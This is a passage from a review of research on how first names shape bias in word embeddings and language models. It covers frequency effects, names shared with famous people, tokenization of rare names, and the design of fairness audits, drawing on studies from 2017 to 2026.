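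Frequency-neutral embeddings come in two main kinds. *All-but-the-Top* (2017) alters vectors after training by subtracting the average of all word vectors from each one, then removing the few directions in which the vectors vary most, since these largely reflect frequency. Gong and colleagues instead change the training by adding a second model, a discriminator, that predicts from a word's vector whether the word is common or rare. The embedding is trained both to do its usual task and to make the discriminator less accurate, so common and rare words end up mixed together. Both methods could also remove real information. If Black-associated names are rarer, a direction that separates common from rare words will also partly separate the two groups of names.

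Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, tried the second method on more than 500,000 articles from 47 American news outlets. Their WEATs included one on White-associated and Black-associated names. Based on research in psychology, they expected more bias in conservative outlets than in liberal ones. The results from standard word2vec vectors did not match this expectation well. Results from the alternatives they tried, including vectors from BERT, came closer but did not fully match it. The test is indirect because the psychological research is about people's attitudes, and an outlet's articles may not reflect its readers' attitudes.

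Researchers can also balance word frequencies before measuring associations. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing sets of words with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents at random until the frequencies match. They acknowledge that this is difficult with long lists, because duplicating a document for one word also duplicates any other listed words in it. Ethayarajh and colleagues propose replacing cosine similarity with a dot product, which avoids dividing by the length of a word's vector. But their measure needs natural pairs such as "man" and "woman", and a pleasant word like "rainbow" has no obvious unpleasant counterpart.

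Researchers can also avoid embeddings and calculate PMI directly from counts. PMI did better than embeddings on the shuffled-text test, although Valentini and colleagues found that its gender scores were skewed slightly male at every frequency. Counts also make significance easier to test. When Valentini and colleagues measured the gender associations of occupations, a permutation test on word2vec scores found only two significant, because there were only 16 gendered words to rearrange. A test based on counts found most of the associations significant. However, PMI scores are still noisy for very rare names.

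*Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues, 2024) shows how to measure this noise in GloVe. The method holds the context vectors fixed, so that finding a word's own vector becomes a regression on its co-occurrence counts, and then calculates the margin of error as for any regression. Rare words get wide margins. The method can't handle the rarest words, because a word needs more distinct neighbours than its vector has numbers. With vectors of 300 numbers, only 36% of the words in a New York Times corpus qualify, compared with 96% for vectors of 50. The method also measures only random error, so it wouldn't correct a systematic pull of common names towards common words.

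Dropping rare names, as many researchers do, can also distort the result. Vallebueno and colleagues measured how much closer Asian surnames were than White surnames to words such as "devious" and "bizarre" in American texts from 1900 to 1999. The more common surnames had the stronger negative association, the opposite of what van Loon and colleagues' mechanism predicts, so using only the most common surnames exaggerated the bias. Vallebueno and colleagues think the association was stronger for common surnames because many of them belong to historical figures, such as Gandhi and Mao.

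## Names shared with famous people

A first name can pick up the associations of one famous person, as surnames like Gandhi and Mao do. Donald was the 15th most common man's name in the 1990 US census, yet much of what people wrote about anyone called Donald in the late 2010s was about Donald Trump. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) tested how such people affect what language models associate with their first names. The models are from 2018 and 2019 and long out of date, but they learned from different kinds of text, which makes it easier to trace the associations to a source.

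### The next word after a first name

Shwartz and colleagues gave each model a short text ending in a first name and recorded the most probable next word. The text was the name alone, a news report from CNN, a new biography, or an introduction of the writer's best friend. The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model trained on web pages. A dash means the most probable next word was not a famous person's surname.

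| First name | Rank in census | News mentions of the person, 2018 | Name alone | News report | Biography | Best friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald | 15 | 2,844,894 | Trump 70.8% | Trump 99.0% | Trump 93.2% | Trump 34.1% |
| Hillary | 788 | 373,952 | Clinton 80.9% | Clinton 91.6% | Clinton 82.9% | Clinton 46.5% |
| Robert | 3 | 322,466 | B. Reich 2.1% | Mueller 82.2% | F. Kennedy 13.5% | – |
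| Bernie | 757 | 97,104 | Sanders 66.8% | Sanders 95.9% | Sanders 84.8% | Sanders 24.9% |
| Marco | 363 | 56,224 | Rubio 15.2% | Rubio 98.1% | Polo 68.4% | – |

The model used context to complete "Marco" as a senator's name in a news report and a Venetian merchant's in a biography. "Trump" is a sensible guess after "A new report from CNN says that Donald". But someone introducing a best friend called Donald almost never means the president, so 34.1% is far too high for "Trump" in that context.

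How strongly a first name is associated with a famous person seems to depend on that person's share of everything written about people with the name, not on fame alone, so a moderately famous person can dominate a rare name. The news mentioned Robert Mueller almost as often as Hillary Clinton, but "Hillary" alone gave "Clinton" a probability of 80.9%, while "Robert" alone hardly pointed to anyone. There are many more other Roberts to write about than other Hillarys.

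Shwartz and colleagues also point out that GPT-2 XL, given only the name Richard, completed it as that of the white supremacist Richard B. Spencer. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the first step towards that name, though the most probable continuation, had a probability of only 2.1%.

### The role of the training text

Shwartz and colleagues repeated the test with about 70 people from the 2018 news and about 60 historical figures. The table shows how often each model's most probable continuation was the person's surname, averaged over the four contexts:

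| Model | Main training text | People in the news | Historical figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Fiction | 5.3% | 17.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | Web pages | 44.7% | 33.6% |
| XLNet-large | Web pages | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| Transformer-XL | Wikipedia | 15.2% | 42.2% |

GPT-2 XL was trained on web pages that included news articles but not Wikipedia, and it did better on people in the news than on historical figures. Transformer-XL, which was trained on Wikipedia, did better on historical figures. This reversal is good evidence that the training text is responsible for the difference. If one model were just better at memorizing names, it should have done better than the other on both lists.

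The comparison doesn't control for the models' design, size and tokenizer, or for how much training text they had and when it was collected. XLNet-large was also trained mainly on web pages, but it completed the names of people in the news only half as often as GPT-2 XL did. The four versions of GPT-2 were trained on the same kind of text, but with no context the smallest completed 22.5% of the news names and the largest 50.7%. The text probably determines which people a model links to a name, while the strength of the link also depends on the model. A cleaner test would train one model design on several kinds of text, or remove the articles about one person and train again, as Brunet and colleagues did with embeddings.

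Famous names still appear just as unevenly in training data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) searched a large collection of captioned web images for the names of about 48,000 well-known people, and found Donald Trump's name more than twice as often as anyone else's.

### Recovering a hidden name

Shwartz and colleagues also looked for signs other than surnames that a model's training data includes a particular person. They had each model continue sentences such as "Donald is a" 50 times per name, using common American names and the first names of people in the news. They then removed the name from each text and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the remaining words, which of two names of the same gender the text was about.

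The F1 score measures the classifier's success by combining the share of texts assigned to a name that really belong to it with the share of that name's texts that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing between two names scores about 0.5. In GPT-2 XL, the average over all names was 0.549, so the classifier could hardly tell the texts for most names apart. The scores were much higher for Donald (0.922), Bernie (0.966) and Hillary (0.869).

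A name can score highly without having a famous bearer. Virginia and Irma also scored highly in GPT-2 XL, probably because they are also the names of a state and a hurricane. In XLNet-large, Brittany had the highest score, although the researchers' lists include no famous person with that name. With only 50 texts per name, some of these scores may be noise.

Shwartz and colleagues compared only names of the same gender, and they acknowledge that their list of common names consists mostly of stereotypically White and Western ones. This leaves much less demographic variation for a classifier to detect, so the low average does not necessarily conflict with the clusters that Swinger and colleagues found, in which ordinary names carried information about race and age.

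### Sentiment and toxicity

A link to a famous person can also change how a program judges a sentence. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) tested two classifiers, one that rates a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1 and one that rates its sentiment from −1 to 1. "I hate Justin Timberlake" got a toxicity score of 0.90, while "I hate Rihanna" got 0.69. But the sentiment classifier rated the Rihanna sentence as more negative, at −0.60 compared with −0.30 for Timberlake, so a name can have different associations in different programs.

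For a larger test, Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources and replaced a "he" or "she" in each comment with the names of controversial public figures. The highest and lowest scores for a comment differed on average by 0.10 to 0.12 for toxicity and 0.36 to 0.42 for sentiment. These gaps depend on the two most extreme names, and the standard deviation across names was much smaller, about 0.02 for toxicity and 0.07 for sentiment. Names of politicians and actors tended to raise the toxicity score more than names of musicians and athletes.

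Small differences in toxicity scores matter when a website removes every comment above some threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues report that, depending on the threshold, roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label. Their measure counts changes in both directions. Suppose the classifier labels 100 comments toxic when they contain a pronoun. When a name replaces the pronoun, 20 of these lose the label and 20 other comments gain it. Then 40 of the 120 comments labelled toxic in either version have changed, or 33%, although only 20% of the original 100 lost the label.

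Some differences in score between names are appropriate. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get different sentiment scores. They suggest averaging a comment's score over many names or varying the names in the training data, but either method would remove these useful differences along with the unwanted ones.

Prabhakaran and colleagues used the names of particular celebrities, so their results don't show whether other people with the same first name are affected. Shwartz and colleagues come closer to testing this. They took language models' continuations of "Donald is a" and similar prompts, ran them through a sentiment classifier, and averaged the negative scores for each name. In GPT-2 XL, Donald scored 0.546, nearly three standard deviations above the average of 0.331. They give the hypothetical example of a program that rejects a job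 applicant called Donald because of this negative association.

The sentiment results are less clear than those for surnames. The most negative name in GPT-2 XL was Alice, at 0.620, and neither list had a famous Alice. In GPT-2 large, Donald was not among the ten most negative names. The texts about Donald may also contain the word "Trump", and Prabhakaran and colleagues showed that a name alone can change a sentiment classifier's score. Some of the negative sentiment may therefore come from the classifier rather than from what GPT-2 wrote.

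### Swapping two names in a question

Shwartz and colleagues also tested whether names affect a task in which they should be interchangeable. They wrote 26 short texts with slots for two names, each with a question whose answer was one of the two people. For example, a text might say that Hillary lent Donna a ladder and ask who owns it. Swapping the names should change the answer from Hillary to Donna. The researchers counted how often a model instead changed its answer from the lender to the borrower, or the reverse, after a swap.

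They tested models that other training had already adapted to answering questions. SQuAD is a set of questions about short passages, and Winogrande is a set of puzzles about which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Some models had first had extra training on RACE, a collection of reading exams. The results for RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, were:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers changed by the swap | Changed in the five most affected texts |
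|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.2% | 9.8% | 31.2% |
| RACE, then SQuAD | 87.9% | 7.7% | 33.8% |
| Winogrande | 90.5% | 2.5% | 12.7% |
| RACE, then Winogrande | 96.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The extra training on exams reduced the overall effect in both cases, though not in the five most affected texts for the SQuAD model. Extra training on Winogrande seems to have helped much more. Shwartz and colleagues suggest that its many examples with interchangeable names trained the models to ignore who the names might belong to. They tested only a few combinations, so it is hard to say which feature of the extra data was responsible.

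In the SQuAD model without RACE, swaps that involved Hillary changed 34.6% of answers, more than for any other name. Emily was next at 19.6%, although the lists contain no famous Emily, so fame explains only part of the effect. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) found more broadly that renaming the people and things in a text lowered accuracy across five datasets and three types of model.

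Some recent models have the same problem. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tested whether models notice mock politeness, and four of five models lost between 3.5 and 9.7 percentage points on average when the characters were renamed. *STAGE* (2026) asked four models about 151 screenplays, and the losses from renaming were too small to distinguish from zero. Because both tests rename characters, a model may do worse because it can no longer recall the plot, even if the first name has no associations of its own.

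Two other results suggest that how often a name appears in the training text is a poor guide to its effect. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in 100 documents with invented ones and found no clear relationship between how common the real names were in a model's training text and how much its accuracy changed. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between named scientists. They made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one (8.2% compared with 13.5% in one setting). The paper attributes the mistakes to specific links, such as one between a scientist and a university, rather than a general preference for famous names.

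### Shared first names in models of 2026

Wang and Song (2026) ran the most direct recent test of namesakes in *When the Text Is Silent*. They took 995 people with heavily viewed Wikipedia biographies and, for each, wrote short texts about an ordinary person with the same full name. One text said only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. They asked three models for the person's occupation, age and country, and told them to answer only from the text. They then repeated the questions with control names, including one that shared only the first name and one that was unrelated.

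When someone in a text shared a famous person's full name, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation 17.0% of the time, even though the text didn't give one. It never did this when only the first name matched, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did it with any name. The effect in GPT-5.6 Luna was much larger for people who had attracted attention steadily (30.7 points) than for those known from a single month (7.3 points). Adding a one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a name with someone famous removed the effect.

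Wang and Song also had the models rate job applicants' suitability for leadership from notes that mentioned only hobbies. A famous full name raised the rating by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale in Gemini 3.8 Flash. The increase of 0.22 points in GPT-5.6 Luna did not clearly replicate in the data the researchers had set aside for confirmation. Sharing only a first name with a famous person made no reliable difference in any model.

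This suggests that recent models are better at separating Donald Trump from other Donalds, but the test was easier in one respect because every control name included a surname, which already shows that the person isn't Trump. The 2020 experiments used "Donald" alone. Résumés usually include a surname, but many messages and stories don't, and Wang and Song didn't test first names alone.

### One famous person or a whole group

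Researchers often use first names to represent demographic groups, but a model may associate a name with one famous person. If a model links Donald to Trump, that link is not evidence of how it treats men, White people or people born in the 1940s. Researchers who use the name to represent one of these groups can mistake the model's associations with Trump for associations with the whole group.

Suppose an audit uses five White-associated names and five Black-associated names, including Jamal. The program being audited gives every résumé 70 points except Jamal's, which gets 60 because many of the articles in its training data that mention a Jamal are about the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The Black-associated names average 68, 2 points below the White-associated names, although four of the five scored 70. With 50 names per group and Jamal still the only exception, the gap would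 be 0.2 points. Repeating the audit with five names per group thousands of times would make the 2-point gap statistically certain, but it wouldn't show that the gap has anything to do with race.

A gap of this size is realistic. *AgentFairBench* (2026), an audit with five names in each of six groups, found differences of 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 between the highest and lowest groups in the four hiring tests with significant results. The paper acknowledges that five names per group are too few to separate the effect of a name from that of a group. It also reports results recalculated without each name in turn. This is a useful check for a single influential name, but it can miss a problem that several names share. For example, a list of Black men's names in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) includes Denzel, Kareem and Shaquille as well as Jamal, so removing one of them leaves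 the other three.

A famous person may not belong to the group that their name is supposed to represent. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) lists Meghan as a White woman's name, but the best-known Meghan is Meghan Markle, whose mother is Black. In one of the models that Shwartz and colleagues tested, swaps involving Meghan changed more answers than swaps involving any other name.

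Invented names can help separate associations with a famous person from associations with a group. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences and asked seven models, in six languages, how positive each sentence was about the person. The models gave more positive answers for politicians of the left and centre and more negative ones for those of the far right, and larger models showed this more strongly. When the researchers replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country, most of the differences disappeared, so they had come from the particular politicians. Some smaller differences remained, with women's names getting slightly more positive answers than men's, and Russian and other non-Western names getting more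 negative ones. These are better candidates for group associations, though the researchers didn't check whether the invented names had political associations of their own.

Names shared with famous people don't always distort a group comparison. In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to choose an employee from a list of ten Mainland Chinese and ten Taiwanese full names, and most models preferred the Taiwanese ones. One frequent choice, Wang Jun Kai, is a celebrity's name, so the researchers checked whether models chose names more often if they were common on the web. Most models showed no significant relationship, and one of these, Baichuan-2, chose two celebrity names less often than chance. Only ChatGLM-2 showed a weak preference for names that were common online. The check is indirect, because a name can also be common online because many ordinary people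 have it. Lyu and colleagues found that the models' preferences for certain written characters and the way tokenizers split the names explained the choices better. Nayeem and Rafiei also found differences in tokenization between otherwise similar American names.

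## Rare names and names split into pieces

Many first names hardly appear in training text. Van Loon and colleagues argued that rarity alone can make a name look disliked in a static embedding. Rarity also affects a language model's input, because tokenizers tend to keep common names whole and split rare ones into pieces.

### How often each group's names appear

Wolfe and Caliskan counted how often each of their 3,757 names, labelled by gender and race, appears in the training text of four language models from 2018 and 2019: BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. Much of this text is not public, so they used reconstructions. The table shows each group's median count in Wikipedia, which BERT was trained on, and in C4, which T5 was trained on. It also shows the share of the group's names that each model represents as a single token.

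| Names of | Median count, Wikipedia | Median count, C4 | Single token in BERT | Single token in T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 28,455 | 163,014 | 62% | 33% |
| Black men | 21,857 | 125,743 | 56% | 22% |
| Asian men | 10,102 | 66,661 | 33% | 20% |
| Hispanic men | 8,384 | 30,760 | 33% | 12% |
| White women | 5,968 | 41,710 | 31% | 12% |
| Asian women | 5,660 | 32,257 | 22% | 20% |
| Hispanic women | 3,372 | 13,149 | 12% | 7% |
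| Black women | 1,566 | 16,843 | 8% | 3% |

In C4, the median White man's name appears almost ten times as often as the median Black woman's name. Gender can matter more than race, since the median Black man's name appears three times as often as the median White woman's. Wolfe and Caliskan write that every group of men's names has a higher median frequency than every group of women's names, but their figure for Hispanic men is lower than those for White and Asian women.

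The researchers did not divide these counts by the number of people who have each name, so the counts don't show that writers neglect particular groups. White Americans outnumber the other groups, so there are more people with their names to write about. American parents also choose from a wider range of names for girls than for boys, so fewer people share each girls' name. Whatever the reason, a model gets far fewer examples of some groups' names than of others'.

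### How a name gets its own token

Common names tend to get their own token because tokenizers also build their vocabulary from counts. GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text. Each join adds an entry to the vocabulary, and the process stops at a fixed number of entries. If the sample contains "Emily" 10,000 times and "Emilee" 20 times, the algorithm will probably join "Emily" into one token before the vocabulary is full. "Emilee" stays in pieces because many other pairs occur more than 20 times, and they fill the vocabulary first.

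Wolfe and Caliskan measured the correlation between a name's frequency and whether it is a single token. Spearman's correlation, which compares the names' rankings on the two measures rather than their exact values, ranged from 0.63 in T5 to 0.84 in BERT.

Length also affects whether a name is split. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) suggests that Asian names are often single tokens because they are short, with 4.4 letters on average compared with about 6.5 for Black and Hispanic names.

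One figure in Wolfe and Caliskan's results looks wrong. They report that 54.1% of Black women's names are single tokens in GPT-2, slightly more than the share of White men's names, but they also write that White men's names have the highest single-token share in every model. The figure may be a misprint for 5.4%.

### Putting the pieces back together

Splitting a name need not do any harm, because language models learn to reassemble words. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied this process by taking ordinary English words that a tokenizer keeps whole and feeding them to models in pieces. In Llama 2, a model from 2023, much of the reassembly happens in the second layer, which carries a weak signal from the first piece to the last and combines it with the information already held there. In the twelve models they tested, most of the reassembly took place in the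 first 6% to 30% of the layers.

The result depends heavily on where the split falls. When the researchers split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted sensible next words such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", the predictions included "raft" and "iet", presumably because the model treated the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". They also compared each split word's vector late in the network with the vector for the whole word. The most probable next token was the same for the split and whole word 78% of the time among the fifth of words whose vectors matched most closely, but only 24% of the time among the fifth whose vectors matched least.

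An earlier study, *From Tokens to Words* (2024), looked at words that a tokenizer splits in normal use. It reports that the whole word could usually be read from the model's vector for the last piece after three to five layers, but that this never worked for 23% of split words. If first names behave similarly, a model will recognise most split names but fail to put some of them together.

### Rare names and context

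Wolfe and Caliskan also measured how much a model's representation of a name changes with the sentence. They collected 1,000 sentences from Reddit that mention someone called Taylor and replaced Taylor with each of the other names in turn, so that "I saw Taylor last week" became "I saw Latisha last week". For each name, they calculated self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between the name's vectors over all pairs of sentences. A name with a self-similarity of 1 has the same vector in every sentence, as it would in a static embedding.

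Rare names had higher self-similarity in all four models, with Spearman correlations between frequency and self-similarity of −0.52 to −0.76. Split names also had higher self-similarity, averaging 0.84 in the layer of BERT that best matched people's ratings of word meaning, compared with 0.77 for single-token names. The models therefore used the surrounding sentence less when the name was rare.

One possible explanation is underfitting, where the model has learned so little about a rare name that it hardly changes the stored vectors it starts from. Another is overfitting, where the model may have learned a few sentences too well and treats every new Latisha much like the ones in its training data. Wolfe and Caliskan reasoned that an underfitted name should stay close to its stored vectors and an overfitted one should move away from them. Using a 0-to-1 similarity index, they found that rare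 names had moved further than common ones in almost every layer they examined, and they concluded that the models overfit rare names.

The inference is reasonable but indirect, because splitting could produce both results without overfitting. If a tokenizer splits Latisha into "Lat" and "isha", the stored vectors for these pieces contain little about a person, so the model has to change them more than it changes the single vector stored for Emily. In GPT-2, which reads from left to right, "isha" always follows "Lat" in this name, so part of the context for "isha" is the same in every sentence. Most rare names are split, and the correlations cover split and single-token names together. Comparing rare and common names that are all single tokens would be a better test of overfitting.

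### Rare names and unpleasant words

Wolfe and Caliskan then gave each name a pleasantness score, using a version of the WEAT for single words. Among the Asian, Black and Hispanic names in BERT, the rarer ones were more associated with unpleasant words, with a Spearman correlation of 0.492 between frequency and pleasantness.

This fits what van Loon and colleagues proposed for static embeddings, but the result depends on the model and the word lists. It appeared in BERT with the lists of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, but with eight of each, the correlation was −0.02. With the longer lists, the correlation was close to zero in GPT-2 and T5 and slightly negative in XLNet. The only other sizeable positive correlation was 0.23, in T5 with the shorter lists. As in the 2017 test, words about crime and poverty on the longer lists may explain part of the difference.

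For gender, the relationship with frequency was reversed. The more common a woman's name was, the more closely BERT associated it with family rather than career (a correlation of −0.553). More text about women called Amy gives a model more chances to learn the stereotype. Wolfe and Caliskan therefore argue that mentioning under-represented groups more often would not be enough, and that their names must also appear in fair and varied contexts.

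### Separating group from token count

A model that treats Nichelle differently from Nancy may be responding to race, to the number of tokens or to both. An and Rudinger tried to separate the two by varying one while holding the other constant. They sorted 686 names into 24 sets, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups, two genders and three token counts in BERT (one, two or three). Most sets had 30 names.

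The researchers used SODAPOP's multiple-choice questions about social situations, in which the name should make no difference. In one question, Kai makes a wish and truly believes it will come true, and the model has to choose the best description of Kai, which is "a believing person". They generated wrong answers by replacing words in correct ones, which gave them 4.84 million questions.

Each name has a profile of 736 rates, one for each word tested. Each rate measures how often the model chose a wrong answer containing that word when the question was about that name. For Nichelle, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent", or about 3.4%.

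To compare two sets of names, the researchers averaged three random profiles from each set, assigned every name to the set with the closer average, and counted the correct assignments. If the model treated both sets alike, about half would be correct. In BERT, accuracy was close to 100% in nearly all comparisons. Even with the number of tokens held at one, Black women's names were perfectly separable from White women's names. Black women's names with one token also had different profiles from those with three, a difference that race and gender can't explain. Single-token Asian women's and men's names were an exception and couldn't be told apart. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker.

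An accuracy near 100% shows that the profiles differ consistently, but it doesn't show how large the differences are or whether they hurt anyone. A tiny difference in the same direction for every name would be enough to produce that accuracy. An and Rudinger also didn't hold the names' frequency in the training text constant. Single-token names were more common, so some of the apparent effect of token count may come from frequency. Two-token and three-token names had similar frequencies, so comparing those two groups is a fairer test.

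The researchers then tried to remove the differences by training BERT on copies of the training questions with names spread evenly across groups and token counts, which made the dataset 16 times larger. The sets of names remained largely separable, which suggests that the differences come mostly from pretraining, the initial training on ordinary text, and not from the questions. In an experiment with a different list of names, An tested four debiasing methods on BERT, and White women's names could still be distinguished from White men's with at least 88% accuracy.

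### Who gets a token today

The models in these experiments are old, but current tokenizers still treat groups' names differently. Nayeem and Rafiei checked 497,583 first names, drawn mainly from Florida's voter register of June 2022, against the eight distinct tokenizers used by 12 models. Only 23,095 names, or 4.6%, were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all eight.

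Even these counts are generous, because a name qualified if any of eight versions of it, differing in capitalisation and spacing, was a single token. A name that is also an ordinary word, such as Grace, can qualify through its lower-case form. By this rule, GPT-5's tokenizer has single tokens for 13,575 of the names, but for only 6,769 when they are capitalised and follow a space, as names usually do in a sentence.

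To compare groups, the researchers selected 7,469 names that had at least 100 bearers and belonged clearly to one racial or ethnic group and one gender. The table shows how many were a single token in at least one tokenizer:

| | Women's names | Men's names | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12.1% | 25.2% | 17.6% |
| Hispanic | 16.7% | 37.5% | 24% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 35.6% | 57.3% | 46.4% |
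| White | 35.1% | 64.8% | 47.2% |

By these figures, the odds of being a single token are about 0.24 times as high for a Black-associated name as for a White-associated one. When Nayeem and Rafiei adjusted for gender, length and the number of people with the name, the ratio rose to 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.50. If half of a group of White-associated names were single tokens, a ratio of 0.42 would mean that about 30% of Black-associated names of the same gender, length and popularity were too. The ratio was 0.47 for Hispanic-associated names and 1.55 for Asian-associated ones.

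The adjustment uses the number of people who have a name, not how often the name appears in text. Two names with 5,000 bearers each can differ greatly in how often novelists and journalists write them. The remaining gap could therefore arise because Black-associated names appear less often per bearer in the text used to build tokenizers, even if no tokenizer designer preferred one group's names.

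### Matched pairs of names

Nayeem and Rafiei next tested whether models represent single-token names differently from otherwise similar names that are split. They used 200 pairs of names, with 25 pairs for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. One name in each pair was a single token in three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B), and the other took two or three tokens in all three. The paired names were similar in length, number of bearers and strength of association with their group. Emily and Emilee, the researchers' standard example, would be poorly matched by these criteria because far more people are named Emily.

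The models read a short file on a fellowship applicant, a job applicant, a patient or someone seeking a business loan. Each file came in strong, borderline and weak versions, and only the name differed within a pair. The prompt ended with "In one adjective, [NAME] seems", and the researchers looked at the probabilities of certain adjectives as the next word. The score is

S = Σ P(a) × w(a)

where P(a) is the probability of an adjective and w(a) is its weight, on a scale from −5 to 5. For the fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. For the patient, a high score means greater concern, so "worried" counts as positive and "healthy" as negative. If 2 percentage points of probability moved from "lacking" to "excellent", the fellowship score would rise by 0.02 × 8.13, or about 0.16.

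Nayeem and Rafiei took these probabilities from a hidden state, the vector a model computes at an intermediate layer, rather than from the final output. They used half of the pairs to choose the adjectives and one layer for each model, and the other half to measure the gaps. The table shows the average score for single-token names minus the average for split names. The last column gives the same difference for the final output.

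| Prompt | All three models | Qwen | Llama | Ministral | All three, final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 0.131 | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | −0.027 |
| Hiring | 0.072 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | −0.100 |
| Clinical concern | 0.059 | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | −0.213 |
| Lending | 0.051 | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.081 |

The average gaps are all positive, both overall and within each of the eight demographic groups, but more than 90% of each average comes from Qwen. The gaps are small in Llama and close to zero in Ministral. The average fellowship gap of 0.131 is equivalent to moving about 1.6 percentage points of probability from "lacking" to "excellent".

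By the final output, the hiring gap had reversed, and the models gave more favourable adjectives to the split names. When the researchers extended the experiment to eight models, seven clearly favoured split names at the output of the hiring prompt.

The gaps also depend on training that leaves the tokenizer unchanged. The clinical gap was 1.54 in the version of Qwen that had only been pretrained and −0.06 in the version trained further to act as an assistant. The number of tokens can't explain this difference because both versions split the names identically. Nayeem and Rafiei measured the two versions at different layers, though, which may explain part of it.

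### Changing the hidden states

To test whether such differences can affect a decision, the researchers altered hidden states directly. They first calculated a direction from the model's representations of unfavourable adjectives to those of favourable ones. Then, using a separate set of 200 pairs, they presented two candidates with identical files and one place to fill. In one run, they pushed the single-token name towards the favourable end and the split name towards the unfavourable end. In the other, they did the opposite.

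The probability of choosing the single-token name differed between the two runs by 0.153 in Qwen, 0.155 in Llama and 0.094 in Ministral. It moved in the expected direction for all 200 pairs in Qwen and Llama, and for 195 in Ministral. In Qwen and Llama, pushing along random or unrelated directions had less effect. In Ministral, the difference from these controls was clear only when the researchers made the change two layers earlier.

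This shows that the models use the information along this direction when they choose a candidate. It doesn't show that splitting a name changes the choice, because the researchers chose the size of the shift and the number of tokens in each name stayed the same.

Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that they could not observe how often each name appeared in pretraining, so they describe splitting as a predictor of the gaps and not as an isolated cause. This limit is serious because tokenizers give single tokens to names that are common in text. When only one name in a matched pair is a single token, that name has probably appeared more often in pretraining, even though both names have equally many bearers.

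A cleaner experiment would feed a model the same name once as "Emily" and once as "Em" and "ily", as Busigin and Pinter did with ordinary words. The name's history in the training text would then be the same in both cases. But common names are rarely split in the training text, so the model might handle "Em" and "ily" worse than a name that its tokenizer always splits.

### Whether token count affects choices

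There is little evidence so far that the number of tokens in a name affects whether current models prefer it. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) found no apparent effect in a forced-choice experiment in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, but they judged this from a graph and used only popular names. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that models were indifferent to the length of people's names, which is related to the number of tokens. These results are compatible with Nayeem and Rafiei's finding that gaps often shrank or reversed between the middle of the model and its output.

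Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, measured how well a search model matched professional profiles to queries such as "Who is an experienced doctor?" when only the name in the profile changed. Swapping one name for another changed the score by 11% on average. Swapping in invented strings of letters, which belong to no demographic group, changed it by 14%. Swapping numbers changed it by only 1.5%, so the model was not equally sensitive to every edit. Kong had only five pairs for each kind of swap, so the difference between 11% and 14% means little. But an 11% change after a name swap is not, by itself, evidence that the model responded to race or gender.

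### Comparing names that are not equivalent inputs

Unequal splitting can distort a comparison between two groups of names in either direction. Suppose a program scores every split name 2 points lower than every single-token name and otherwise treats all names the same. If 47% of the White-associated names in an audit are single tokens and 18% of the Black-associated ones are, the White-associated names will score about 0.6 points higher on average. A program that scored split names higher could hide a real racial gap.

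Nayeem and Rafiei recommend that researchers check how the model's tokenizer handles each name, then either balance the groups or report single-token and split names separately. A list balanced for one model may be unbalanced for another. Nancy, for example, is one token in BERT but becomes "N" and "ancy" in GPT-2. Balancing also makes the names less typical. A test restricted to single-token names would leave out at least 88% of the Black women's names in Nayeem and Rafiei's sample, and the remaining names are probably those that appear most often in print. Using only split names for both groups would leave out fewer of the Black women's names.

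Whether to balance the names depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher testing whether a model has learned a negative association with Black people should compare names with similar token counts and, where possible, similar frequencies in the training text. An employer checking whether a screening program puts Black applicants at a disadvantage should not balance them, because real applicants can't choose names that the tokenizer keeps whole. If the program marks down split names, and Black applicants have more of them, balancing the list would remove the disadvantage the employer is looking for.

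## The association tests repeated in language models

A name has no single vector in a language model, so researchers repeating the 2017 tests in these models must decide which numbers represent it. The first attempts compared the vectors of short sentences. Most current methods either ask a model to pair words or use the probabilities it assigns to them.

### Names in template sentences

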